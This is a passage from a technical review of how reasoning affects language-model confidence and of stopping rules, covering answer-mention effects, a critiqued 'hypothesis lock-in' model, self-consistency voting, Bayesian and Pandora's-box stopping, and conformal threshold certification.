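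To test whether the stated answer itself raises confidence, the researchers replaced every exact mention of the final answer in a trace with a mask. They then recomputed the probability of the same answer, so accuracy could not change. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. OK-VQA, the other benchmark in this test, asks questions about images that require outside knowledge. The prediction rejection ratios were:

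| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking the answer recovered 94% of the lost ranking quality on OK-VQA but only 21% on MathVista. A mathematical trace can imply the answer without stating it, as $2x=10$ implies 5. The 21% may also be too low, because random masking made the ranking worse on MathVista, which shows that masking itself does some damage.

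The number of mentions mattered too. Answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

These tests establish the effect for answer probabilities. When the researchers asked the model in a separate prompt whether it was confident in its answer, they found no systematic inflation. This fits their explanation, because the separate prompt included the image, the question and the answer but not the original trace. It is still unclear how much the effect contributes to the overconfidence that Mei and colleagues found, because they looked at the confidence ratings that models stated, not at answer probabilities.

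Althoubi found another sign that reasoning changes what a model's answer probability indicates. He fitted a weighted combination of six confidence signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on. This means that with thinking on, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong when the other five signals were equal. Only Qwen3-8B showed this reversal, as the weight for Qwen3-32B was negative in both modes.

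One case from Fu and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation. The model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, it said all four were symptoms. It then chose bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, which was the correct answer, with about 10 points more confidence than when it answered directly. Nothing in the reasoning supported that option, so writing a trace may raise confidence for other reasons.

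### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath propose that a model commits to an answer at the start and then argues for it. Their "hypothesis lock-in" model has three steps:

1. The model draws an initial hypothesis $h_0$ about the answer.
2. It writes a trace in which every token depends on the question, $h_0$ and the tokens so far.
3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on the question and the trace.

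They measure the consistency of the trace as the share of its first $t$ tokens that support the hypothesis:

$$C_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf 1[R_i\in V_{h_0}]$$

where $R_i$ is the $i$-th token and $V_{h_0}$ is the set of supporting tokens. The proof sketch assumes that the next token becomes no less likely to support $h_0$ as the trace grows, so expected consistency never falls. Confidence is a non-decreasing function of consistency, so expected confidence supposedly never falls either. Correctness depends only on whether $h_0$ was right, which further reasoning can't change. Confidence therefore rises while accuracy stays the same.

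The last part of the argument is circular, because a model whose correctness depends only on the first draw can't, by definition, correct itself. The proof describes what would happen to such a model, but it isn't evidence that real models behave this way. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their hypotheses partway through.

The argument about confidence also has a gap, because expected confidence can change even when expected consistency stays constant. Suppose each token independently supports $h_0$ with probability 0.6, and confidence is 1 if all tokens so far support $h_0$ and 0 otherwise. Expected consistency stays at 0.6, but expected confidence falls from 0.6 after one token to 0.36 after two.

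### The lock-in data

Hiremath and Hiremath also ran an experiment with 47 trick questions and three random seeds. They varied the amount of reasoning through four prompt settings, from asking for a direct answer to asking the model to explore several approaches and check its work. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning training, was tested at all four. A 70-billion-parameter model was tested only with the direct-answer prompt. Of 1,368 responses, 574 were usable. The data exclude responses that hedged instead of giving a number, which could make the rest look overconfident.

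Their thesis is that ECE falls up to some critical amount of reasoning and rises beyond it. The reported results for the 8B model show nearly the reverse. Adding the reported gap to the accuracy gives the mean confidence in the fourth column:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Implied mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
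| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises at first, then falls to its lowest value with the most reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath call this "partial" support for their thesis because the curve isn't monotone. But if their thesis were right, ECE would be highest with the most reasoning.

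If the overconfidence gaps are right, the ECE column is wrong. The paper defines both measures in the usual way, and under those definitions ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap. With a mean confidence of 0.984 and an accuracy of 0.739, ECE must be at least 0.245, but the paper reports 0.015. Every row has the same problem, including the one for the 70B model, which has a gap of 0.155 and an ECE of 0.035. Averaging over seeds can't explain this, since the rule holds for each seed. The paper also claims that the gap exceeds 0.25 at every budget, but two of its four values are slightly lower.

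If the accuracies and gaps are correct, the most extensive reasoning raised accuracy by 28 points and confidence by only 3, so the overconfidence gap halved. Under the lock-in model, accuracy could not have risen. Only the move from brief to step-by-step reasoning fits the thesis, because accuracy fell 8 points while confidence rose slightly. Hiremath and Hiremath put the usable responses at roughly 40 to 50 per budget, so 8 points is about four answers.

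They also point to a logic question that the model got wrong with full confidence both when it answered directly and when it reasoned briefly. But these were separate attempts, and a model with a firm misconception would make the same mistake each time, even if it never committed to anything early in a trace.

The positive slopes that He and colleagues found are better evidence of early commitment, because they come from comparing the start and end of the same piece of reasoning. The pattern appeared with different system prompts, including one that encouraged the model to challenge its initial belief. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness is also consistent with early commitment, although a model could commit at any point in the trace.

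### Repeated checks as new evidence

Checks that share the same errors justify a smaller increase in confidence than independent checks do (see "The choice to continue, commit or decline"). A model that didn't account for this would become more confident every time it repeated itself.

*The Cost of Reasoning* describes an extreme case. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista questions, then had to reason and answer again several times in the same conversation, with all its earlier text still in view. After one repetition, the probability it assigned to its answer was close to 1, and it stayed there.

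Even if the model counted each round as an independent check, its confidence would not usually rise so fast. The check in the earlier examples multiplies the odds by 2.25, so an answer at 0.70 would need five independent passes to exceed 0.99. Copying is a simpler explanation, since the model can predict its next answer from the one it has just given. Under either explanation, an observer sees a final probability close to 1 that the repetition does not justify.

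A model can also repeat an error without access to its earlier text. Althoubi found that separate wrong answers to the same question matched more often when Qwen3 was thinking (see "Stopping when answers are sampled repeatedly").

### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

Confidence can also rise when a model reasons less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested reasoning models on the same problems with and without irrelevant material. In one condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In another, the model had already solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation.

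The plays shortened the models' reasoning traces by up to 74%. With that reduction, Gemini 3 Flash lost less than a point of accuracy on GPQA, but gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA fell from 78.3% to 57.6% when its traces became about two thirds shorter. Most of the lost text came after the first candidate answer. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the plays shortened the part before that answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%.

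In the next experiment, the researchers kept the trace fixed except for its last 64 tokens. They removed those tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write them again, with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also used words such as "But" and "Alternatively" less than half as often.

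They also asked the model to rate its confidence at the same point. It chose the highest of ten levels for the following shares of traces:

| Trace written | No irrelevant text during rating | 16,000 irrelevant tokens during rating |
|---|---|---|
| Without irrelevant text | 62.0% | 90.4% |
| After Shakespeare's plays | 41.2% | 85.4% |

The trace is identical within each row, so its content can't explain the increase in confidence. The irrelevant text adds no evidence about the answer, so the model became more confident for a reason unrelated to whether it was right. Rodionov and colleagues don't claim to know what mechanism inside the network causes this.

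These percentages reflect a small change in mean confidence. Qwen3-32B mostly chose between the top two levels, which represent probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.95, so the shift in the first row raises the mean by about 0.03. When the researchers asked for a number instead, the model mostly gave 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which changes the mean by less than 0.001. The change in behavior is more striking than the change in confidence, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

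More checking recovered some accuracy, and it recovered more when the irrelevant plays were removed from the prompt. Rodionov and colleagues took the traces that models had written after the plays, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the models continue. On 400 olympiad-level problems, Gemma 4 31B went from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, going from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them.

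### Reasoning that lowers confidence

A model can also become less confident by conditioning on its own text. If the trace includes a serious alternative and doesn't rule it out, the final answer becomes harder to predict. This would explain why calibration worsened most when Yoon and colleagues deleted the alternatives and backtracking from traces. On this view, a model's calibration improves when it gives real doubts due weight in its trace, but its confidence becomes inflated when it argues for only one answer.

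The results of the other experiments are mostly consistent with this. The irrelevant text that made Qwen3-32B more confident also made it write fewer words that introduce alternatives. In the lock-in experiment, prompting the model for several approaches produced the highest accuracy and the smallest overconfidence gap. In a trace described by Fu and colleagues, the model made a coherent but mistaken argument and then gave its wrong answer a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The confidence was far too high, but it still gave some information about whether the answer was correct.

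A model may not write down its doubts when it should. Rewards for correct answers alone don't depend on its confidence (see "Training models to stop and to report confidence"), and a model can't express doubt about a problem it doesn't notice.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A model can repeat a mistake because it committed to an answer early or because it has a stable misconception, but a fresh start should reduce only the first kind of repetition. In the experiment by Carlon and colleagues, Qwen3-14B often returned to the same wrong answer when it continued from the opening of a failed reasoning trace. Early commitment would explain this if fresh attempts at those questions produced that answer much less often, but not if they produced it just as often.

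To test whether a model counts the same evidence twice, researchers could add one of two passages to the same reasoning trace. One would go over the existing calculation again, and the other would confirm the result by a different method. Both would have to mention the answer equally often, because mentioning an answer is enough to raise the probability the model assigns to it. A model that weighs evidence properly should gain much more confidence from the new method. If it gained the same amount from both passages, it would be treating repetition as evidence.

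The test that He and colleagues use can detect early commitment, but it misses other kinds of inflation besides a uniform rise in belief. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.6 that a claim is true, and the claim is in fact true 60% of the time. Its reasoning contains no real evidence, but it always ends in certainty, at 1 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%. The average belief is still 0.6, so the change isn't predictable from the start and the model passes the test. But the model is now fully confident and right only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of the time, less often than if it had answered "true" at the start.

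## Stopping when answers are sampled repeatedly

Separate traces each start from scratch, so an early commitment in one cannot carry over to the next. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over the traces' final answers.

Voting over many traces finds the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of traces and six different wrong answers in 10% each. The vote is almost always right, because each wrong answer gets far fewer votes than the right one. If the other 60% of traces all gave the same wrong answer, the vote would almost always be wrong.

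### Adaptive-Consistency

Self-consistency originally used a fixed number of samples, such as 40, for every question. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which counts the answers after each sample and stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead.

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the counts of the two most common answers so far, and let $\theta$ be the leader's true share of the samples that give either of them. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the leader is really ahead is

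$$P(\theta>0.5\mid v_1,v_2)=\frac{\int_{0.5}^{1}\theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1}\theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 0.95. It is 0.938 if the first three answers match and 0.969 if the first four do, so the rule always takes at least four samples. If one answer disagrees, the most common answer needs six votes in total.

Across 17 reasoning and programming benchmarks and three models, Adaptive-Consistency reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average, and by up to 7.9, compared with a fixed budget. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed an average of 10 samples per question instead of 40, while Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, needed about 22. These models are now old, but the rule needs only the final answers, so it works with any model.

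### A prior over answer frequencies

Adaptive-Consistency starts each question with no assumption about how much the samples will agree. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) adds a prior, which is a list of probabilities $p_1>p_2\ge p_3\ge\dots$ for the model's most frequent answer, its second most frequent answer and so on. The prior does not specify which answers these are, so the rule has to infer them from the samples.

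For example, suppose the model gives its top answer 70% of the time and two others 20% and 10% of the time. The first three samples are A, A and B. There are three possibilities for A:

- A is the top answer, and B is one of the other two. The samples then have probability $0.7^2\times(0.2+0.1)=0.147$.
- A is the second answer, which gives $0.2^2\times(0.7+0.1)=0.032$.
- A is the third answer, which gives $0.1^2\times(0.7+0.2)=0.009$.

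The probability that A is the top answer is therefore $0.147/0.188=0.78$. The next two samples are both A:

| Sample | Counts, A and B | Bayesian rule | Adaptive-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A | 2, 0 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| A | 3, 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| A | 4, 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the Bayesian rule stops after five samples. Adaptive-Consistency would need two more votes for A.

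In general, let $n_j$ be the count of the $j$-th most common observed answer, and let $\psi$ be a way of matching the observed answers to ranks in the prior. Then

$$P(\text{leader is the top answer})=\frac{\sum_{\psi:\,\psi(1)=1}\prod_j p_{\psi(j)}^{\,n_j}}{\sum_{\psi}\prod_j p_{\psi(j)}^{\,n_j}}$$

and sampling stops when this reaches $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error the user accepts. The sums become very large when a question attracts many different answers. Eight observed answers can match eight ranks in 40,320 ways.

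Fortunately, most of the counts hardly matter. The most serious rival to the hypothesis that the leader is the top answer is that the leader and the runner-up have swapped places. The first hypothesis is more probable than the second by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{n_1-n_2}$$

so only the leader's margin over the runner-up affects the comparison. In the example, each additional vote of margin multiplies the odds by 3.5. (If only two answers are possible, the whole procedure is a form of Wald's test.) Huang and colleagues therefore track the two highest counts and lump all other answers together. They prove that as $\delta$ approaches zero, this takes as many samples on average as the exact calculation, about

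$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(p_1-p_2)\log(p_1/p_2)}$$

Tracking only the leader's count takes longer, because it loses the margin.

They simulated a model with eight possible answers, the two most likely having probabilities of 50% and 20%. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule took 12.4 samples using two counts, 12.1 using the exact calculation and 13.9 using one count. All three versions found the most likely answer about 96% of the time. Adaptive-Consistency took 24.6 samples but found it 99.5% of the time, so the rule uses fewer samples partly because it accepts more errors. A fairer comparison is the two-count version with a threshold of 0.99, which took 18.1 samples and found the most likely answer 99.2% of the time.

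In practice, nobody knows the frequencies for a new question, so the more realistic version of the rule averages over the frequencies measured on earlier questions. On CommonsenseQA with a threshold of 0.95, this version stopped after a single sample for both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini. Evidently, a single sample matched the top answer on the earlier questions more than 95% of the time on average, which was enough to meet the threshold. The rule's guarantee held across the benchmark as a whole, but hard questions got no more samples than easy ones. Accuracy was 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than with Adaptive-Consistency, which took about five samples.

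The 0.95 also refers only to which answer the model gives most often. On CommonsenseQA, that answer was right in 87.6% of cases. *CITE* (2026) offers a stricter certificate that stays valid whenever sampling stops, but it too certifies only which answer is most frequent.

### Pandora's box and scored answers

Voting doesn't work for an essay or a piece of advice, because no two samples are the same. Developers can instead score each response with a separate model, called a reward model, and keep the one with the highest score. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats deciding how many samples to generate as a Pandora's box problem. In this classic problem, a player pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes, and can stop at any time and keep the best prize so far.

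If all boxes have the same distribution of prizes $v$ and the same price $c$, the best rule is to find the threshold $\tau$ at which the expected improvement equals the price,

$$\mathbb E[\max(v-\tau,0)]=c$$

and stop at the first prize of at least $\tau$. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each sample deducts 0.005. The left side is then $(1-\tau)^2/2$, so $\tau=0.9$. One response in ten scores that high, so the rule draws ten responses on average. If each sample deducts 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the average to five.

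This is the one-step rule from "The choice to continue, commit or decline", but here it does not stop too early. The best score so far can never fall and the distribution stays the same, so if another draw isn't worthwhile now, it never will be.

The distribution of scores is unknown for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the responses so far and set the threshold on the high side, so that uncertainty leads to more draws. Scores also have different scales for different prompts, so they convert each score $v$ into an "acceptance rate",

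$$\min\left(\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\,1\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the estimated 99th percentile of scores for that prompt. A response one point below this benchmark has an acceptance rate of 0.54.

The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 200 prompts. A variant that stops at a target acceptance rate, without weighing improvement against a penalty for each sample, needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed number of draws that reached the same rate. The savings were largest at the strictest targets. The full rule, which does weigh improvement against the penalty, produced a best response that won more than 54% of comparisons at most penalty levels when it used the same average number of samples as a fixed budget. All these results are based on the reward model's scores, so they don't show whether the chosen responses were correct.

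### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Adaptive-Consistency and the Bayesian rule treat samples as independent draws, which they are for a given question and model. But because every sample comes from the same model, a wrong answer that the model gives often can win the vote however many samples the software draws.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family in sets of 50. Agreement only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1's majority answers were no more accurate. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

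The samples came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and did not record the model version. Ding repeated part of the experiment with a fixed prompt and a known version and found the same pattern on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and reasoning may reduce these errors. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

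Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models without reasoning training. Voting made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions, but raised its overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, voting lowered the chance of being right on 65.7% of the questions and raised overall accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3%.

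This is possible because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Suppose the right answer to one question gets 10% of the samples and a wrong answer gets 60%. Voting lowers the chance of success from 10% to almost zero. If the right answer to another question gets 45% and the most common wrong answer gets 30%, voting raises the chance from 45% to nearly 100%. The headline figures also include tiny losses, so they exaggerate the harm.

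Bahuguna then tried taking eight samples, accepting the leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, this used 63% as many samples and left accuracy about the same. Agreement was useful for saving samples but not for identifying the questions where voting would do harm. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

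Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain such agreement in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. In five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement behind wrong majority answers. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The rest may come from differences between the students' prompts, which could make the model's preferences vary from run to run. Such variation would be more than enough to account for it.

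### Shared errors with thinking on and off

These results do not show whether reasoning makes the errors more or less alike. Althoubi tested this on the Qwen3 samples used in the trace-length comparison (see "Stopping signals in the written output"). The full data set has 74,944 samples from 1,171 problems and eight model settings, including four Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 models.

For each problem, he computed the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random from the model's samples, are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

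$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose three of eight samples are right. If the five wrong ones split 2, 2 and 1 among three answers, then $C=(2+2)/20=0.2$ and the right answer wins the vote. If they split 4 and 1, then $C=12/20=0.6$ and a wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

Wrong answers coincided more often with thinking on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on |
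|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

A model makes fewer mistakes with thinking on, so the two averages in a comparison cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two mistakes both with and without thinking. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed a difference in the same direction. Only three of the nine 95% intervals exclude zero, although the paper reports four. Most of the individual differences are therefore uncertain, and the evidence is their consistent direction across two models and five benchmarks. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers only open-weight models with at most 32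 billion parameters.

Althoubi describes the effect as reasoning concentrating a model's errors. This can happen without more traces reaching the common wrong answer, because reasoning may remove careless slips and leave the misconceptions. Suppose that with thinking off, one of eight samples is right, three give the same wrong answer and the other four each give a different wrong answer. $C$ is then $6/42=0.14$. If thinking fixes the four scattered mistakes and changes nothing else, $C$ rises to 1, but the right answer now wins by five votes to three.

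Direct evidence shows that such corrections matter. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% with thinking off to 13.6% with thinking on. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.7, and the factor ranged from 1.4 on GPQA to 6.5 on AMC. On these problems, the way the wrong answers are split can decide the vote, whereas a correct answer with a majority wins however the others split.

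The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it, relative to the number of errors. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points in the four reasoning settings and 3.5 points in the other four. But the reasoning settings had fewer errors to fix, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When at least one sample but fewer than half were right, voting gave the right answer in 9.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.4% without. More concentrated errors would produce this difference, but it could also be due to chance.

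Agreement was still useful evidence with thinking on, although it ranked answers slightly less well than with thinking off. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 was 0.805 with thinking on and 0.869 with it off.

When tokens are limited, one longer trace can be better than a vote. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got 94.8% right with a single thinking trace of about 5,250 tokens. Voting over eight answers generated without thinking took about 9,600 tokens and got 89.4%. Voting over eight thinking traces raised accuracy to 96.4% but took about 42,000 tokens.

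### Weighting votes by confidence

If some traces are more reliable than others, a vote could give their answers more weight. Confidence-weighted voting replaces each answer's count with the total confidence of the samples that gave it. Althoubi tried six signals as weights, including answer probability and trace length, and a combination of all six. Testing these seven weights with eight model settings and five benchmarks made 280 combinations.

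Weighted voting wasn't significantly better than plain voting in any combination after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five combinations had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The two methods had the same result in 98.5% of cases, because it takes a large difference in confidence to change the outcome. For example, a majority of five to three loses only if the minority's average confidence is more than 5/3 times the majority's. When the results differed, weighted voting was right 56.3% of the time, so it may help slightly, but too rarely for the benefit to show up in any single combination. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence traces.

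Bahuguna's experiments suggest why confidence helps so little here. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave its chosen option hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely one. High confidence was somewhat more common among right answers than wrong ones across the whole benchmark, but there was no detectable difference among answers to the same question. Confidence could therefore help separate easy questions from hard ones, but voting requires choosing between answers to a single question.

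### What agreement can warrant

Disagreement among sampled answers is more conclusive than agreement. If a model's most frequent answer to a question makes up 30% of its answers, a single trace can be right at most 30% of the time, whatever the correct answer is. A share of 90% guarantees no minimum accuracy, because the model may be right 90% of the time or never.

Treating the samples as independent evidence would produce extreme overconfidence. If a question had two equally likely answers and each sample were independently right 60% of the time, a vote of 40 to 10 would put the odds at $1.5^{30}$, or about 190,000 to 1, in favor of the majority. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's answers with that much agreement were right about half the time. Drawing 500 samples instead of 50 would measure more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but it would not make the most common answer any more likely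 to be right.

High agreement is therefore a good reason to expect the model to repeat its answer, but Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". To know how often such answers are correct, a user needs labelled results from the same model on similar questions.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the samples are unlikely to share mistakes. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solving a problem in text and writing a program to solve it, and treats matching answers as a very strong signal. An arithmetic slip in the text is unlikely to recur in the program, although a misreading of the question could affect both. Using a second company's model doesn't guarantee different errors either. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

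## Stopping rules with a bound on errors

Developers can also set a stopping rule using questions with known answers. They can test several thresholds on these questions and keep only those that cause few enough mistakes. They can then calculate a statistical limit on how often the chosen threshold will cause mistakes on similar questions.

This works even if the signal is badly calibrated. Suppose a model reports at least 0.98 confidence in nearly every answer but is right only 70% of the time. Stopping at 0.98 would allow too many mistakes, but stopping at 0.995 might be safe, and a test on labelled questions can show whether it is. The test only counts mistakes and never treats 0.995 as a probability. Squaring every confidence value would change the threshold to 0.990 but not where the rule stops. If the signal is poor at separating safe stopping points from unsafe ones, the limit on mistakes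 still holds, but only very cautious thresholds pass the test, so the rule saves few tokens.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Thinking* that a perfectly calibrated signal would make this step almost unnecessary, because choosing a threshold would amount to choosing an error rate. In their experiments, the threshold that produced a given error rate varied widely between signals.

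### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, chooses thresholds in four steps:

1. Choose a risk, such as the share of questions on which stopping early causes a mistake, and the highest acceptable value $\alpha$.
2. List candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
3. Apply a candidate to $n$ held-out labelled questions and count the mistakes, $k$.
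4. Keep it if a rule with a true risk of $\alpha$ would rarely make so few mistakes.

The last step uses the binomial distribution:

$$p=P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k\bigr)$$

The candidate passes if $p$ is at most $\delta$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With a risk limit of 5% and no mistakes, $p$ is $0.95^n$. This is 0.051 for 58 questions and 0.048 for 59, so the test needs at least 59 questions. It needs at least 93 to allow one mistake. With 99 questions, one mistake gives $p=0.039$ and passes, while two give 0.122 and fail. With 500 questions, the test allows 16 mistakes, or 3.2%. A larger sample lets the developers choose a threshold with an observed error rate closer to the 5% limit.

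Testing many thresholds increases the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by going through the list in order and ending at the first failure. Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| Confidence threshold | Mistakes | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0004 | Pass |
| 0.97 | 3 | 0.009 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.026 | Pass |
| 0.93 | 6 | 0.124 | Fail |
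| 0.91 | 4 | – | Never tested |

The developers can use 0.95 but not 0.91, although both caused four mistakes. They can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A simpler correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 101 candidates, each would then need 149 questions without a mistake instead of 59.

The choice of test matters even more. Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed risk:

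$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

With Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a risk of at most 5% at 95% confidence takes 600 questions without a mistake. When Dong and colleagues used it in place of the binomial test, the average token savings of their learned rule fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

The 95% means that if developers repeated the whole procedure with fresh labelled questions, they would keep an unsafe threshold at most 5% of the time. The risk is an average over questions, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is right. The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

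### What counts as a mistake

Two rules can both have a 5% limit and still allow very different behavior. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with full reasoning, and a rule stops it early on all of them:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right both ways | 66 |
| Right with full reasoning, wrong when stopped early | 4 |
| Wrong with full reasoning, right when stopped early | 3 |
| Same wrong answer both ways | 17 |
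| Different wrong answers | 10 |

The early answer differed from the full-reasoning answer on 17% of questions and was wrong on 31%. But it was wrong where the full-reasoning answer was right on only 4%, and stopping early lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

Dong and colleagues limit the 4%, which they call the *lost-correct risk*. Let $F=1$ if full reasoning gives the right answer and $C=1$ if the early-stopped model does. The risk is

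$$R=P(F=1,\,C=0)$$

and accuracy falls by $R-P(F=0,\,C=1)$, which is never more than $R$. A 5% limit therefore also limits the loss of accuracy to 5 points. It doesn't limit how many answers are wrong, because a question that full reasoning also gets wrong can't count as lost.

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) limits how often stopping early gives a different answer from full reasoning. It uses a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the current answer matches the one the model would give after its maximum reasoning budget, so it doesn't need an answer key. The paper also considers limiting wrong answers, but a model may never solve some questions, so even full reasoning might not meet that target. Limiting disagreement also limits lost-correct risk, the chance that stopping early gives a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given a correct one,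 because the two answers differ in every such case.

The paper's loss differs slightly from plain disagreement. If $f$ is the probe's estimated probability of agreement, the loss is $1-f$ when the answers agree and $f$ when they don't. A rule that stops only when $f\ge0.8$ therefore has a loss of at least 0.8 for every disagreement it causes, so a 5% limit on the average loss allows disagreement on at most $0.05/0.8=6.25\%$ of questions. The valid thresholds are those where the test rejects the hypothesis that the risk is too high, although the paper describes them as those where the test fails to reject it.

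Thought Calibration used up to 60% fewer thinking tokens on held-out questions from the dataset it was trained on. On AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, it saved at most 20%, and in the worst case it was only as efficient as a fixed token limit.

Conformal Thinking, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses one threshold for committing to an answer and another for giving up. The upper threshold has a loss of 1 if the model commits to a wrong answer, whether or not more reasoning would have corrected it. The lower one stops the model if its confidence isn't high enough for the number of tokens used:

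$$\lambda_-(t)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega_t-sB)}}$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the number of tokens used by step $t$, $B$ is the maximum, and $c$ sets how sharply the requirement rises from about $l$ to about $u$. With $l=0$, $u=0.9$ and $s=0.5$, a model halfway through its budget needs a confidence of 0.45 to continue.

If the model gives up at step $t$ of $T$, the loss is the share of the remaining steps at which its provisional answer would have been right:

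$$\ell_-=\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathbf 1[\text{answer at step }k\text{ is right}]$$

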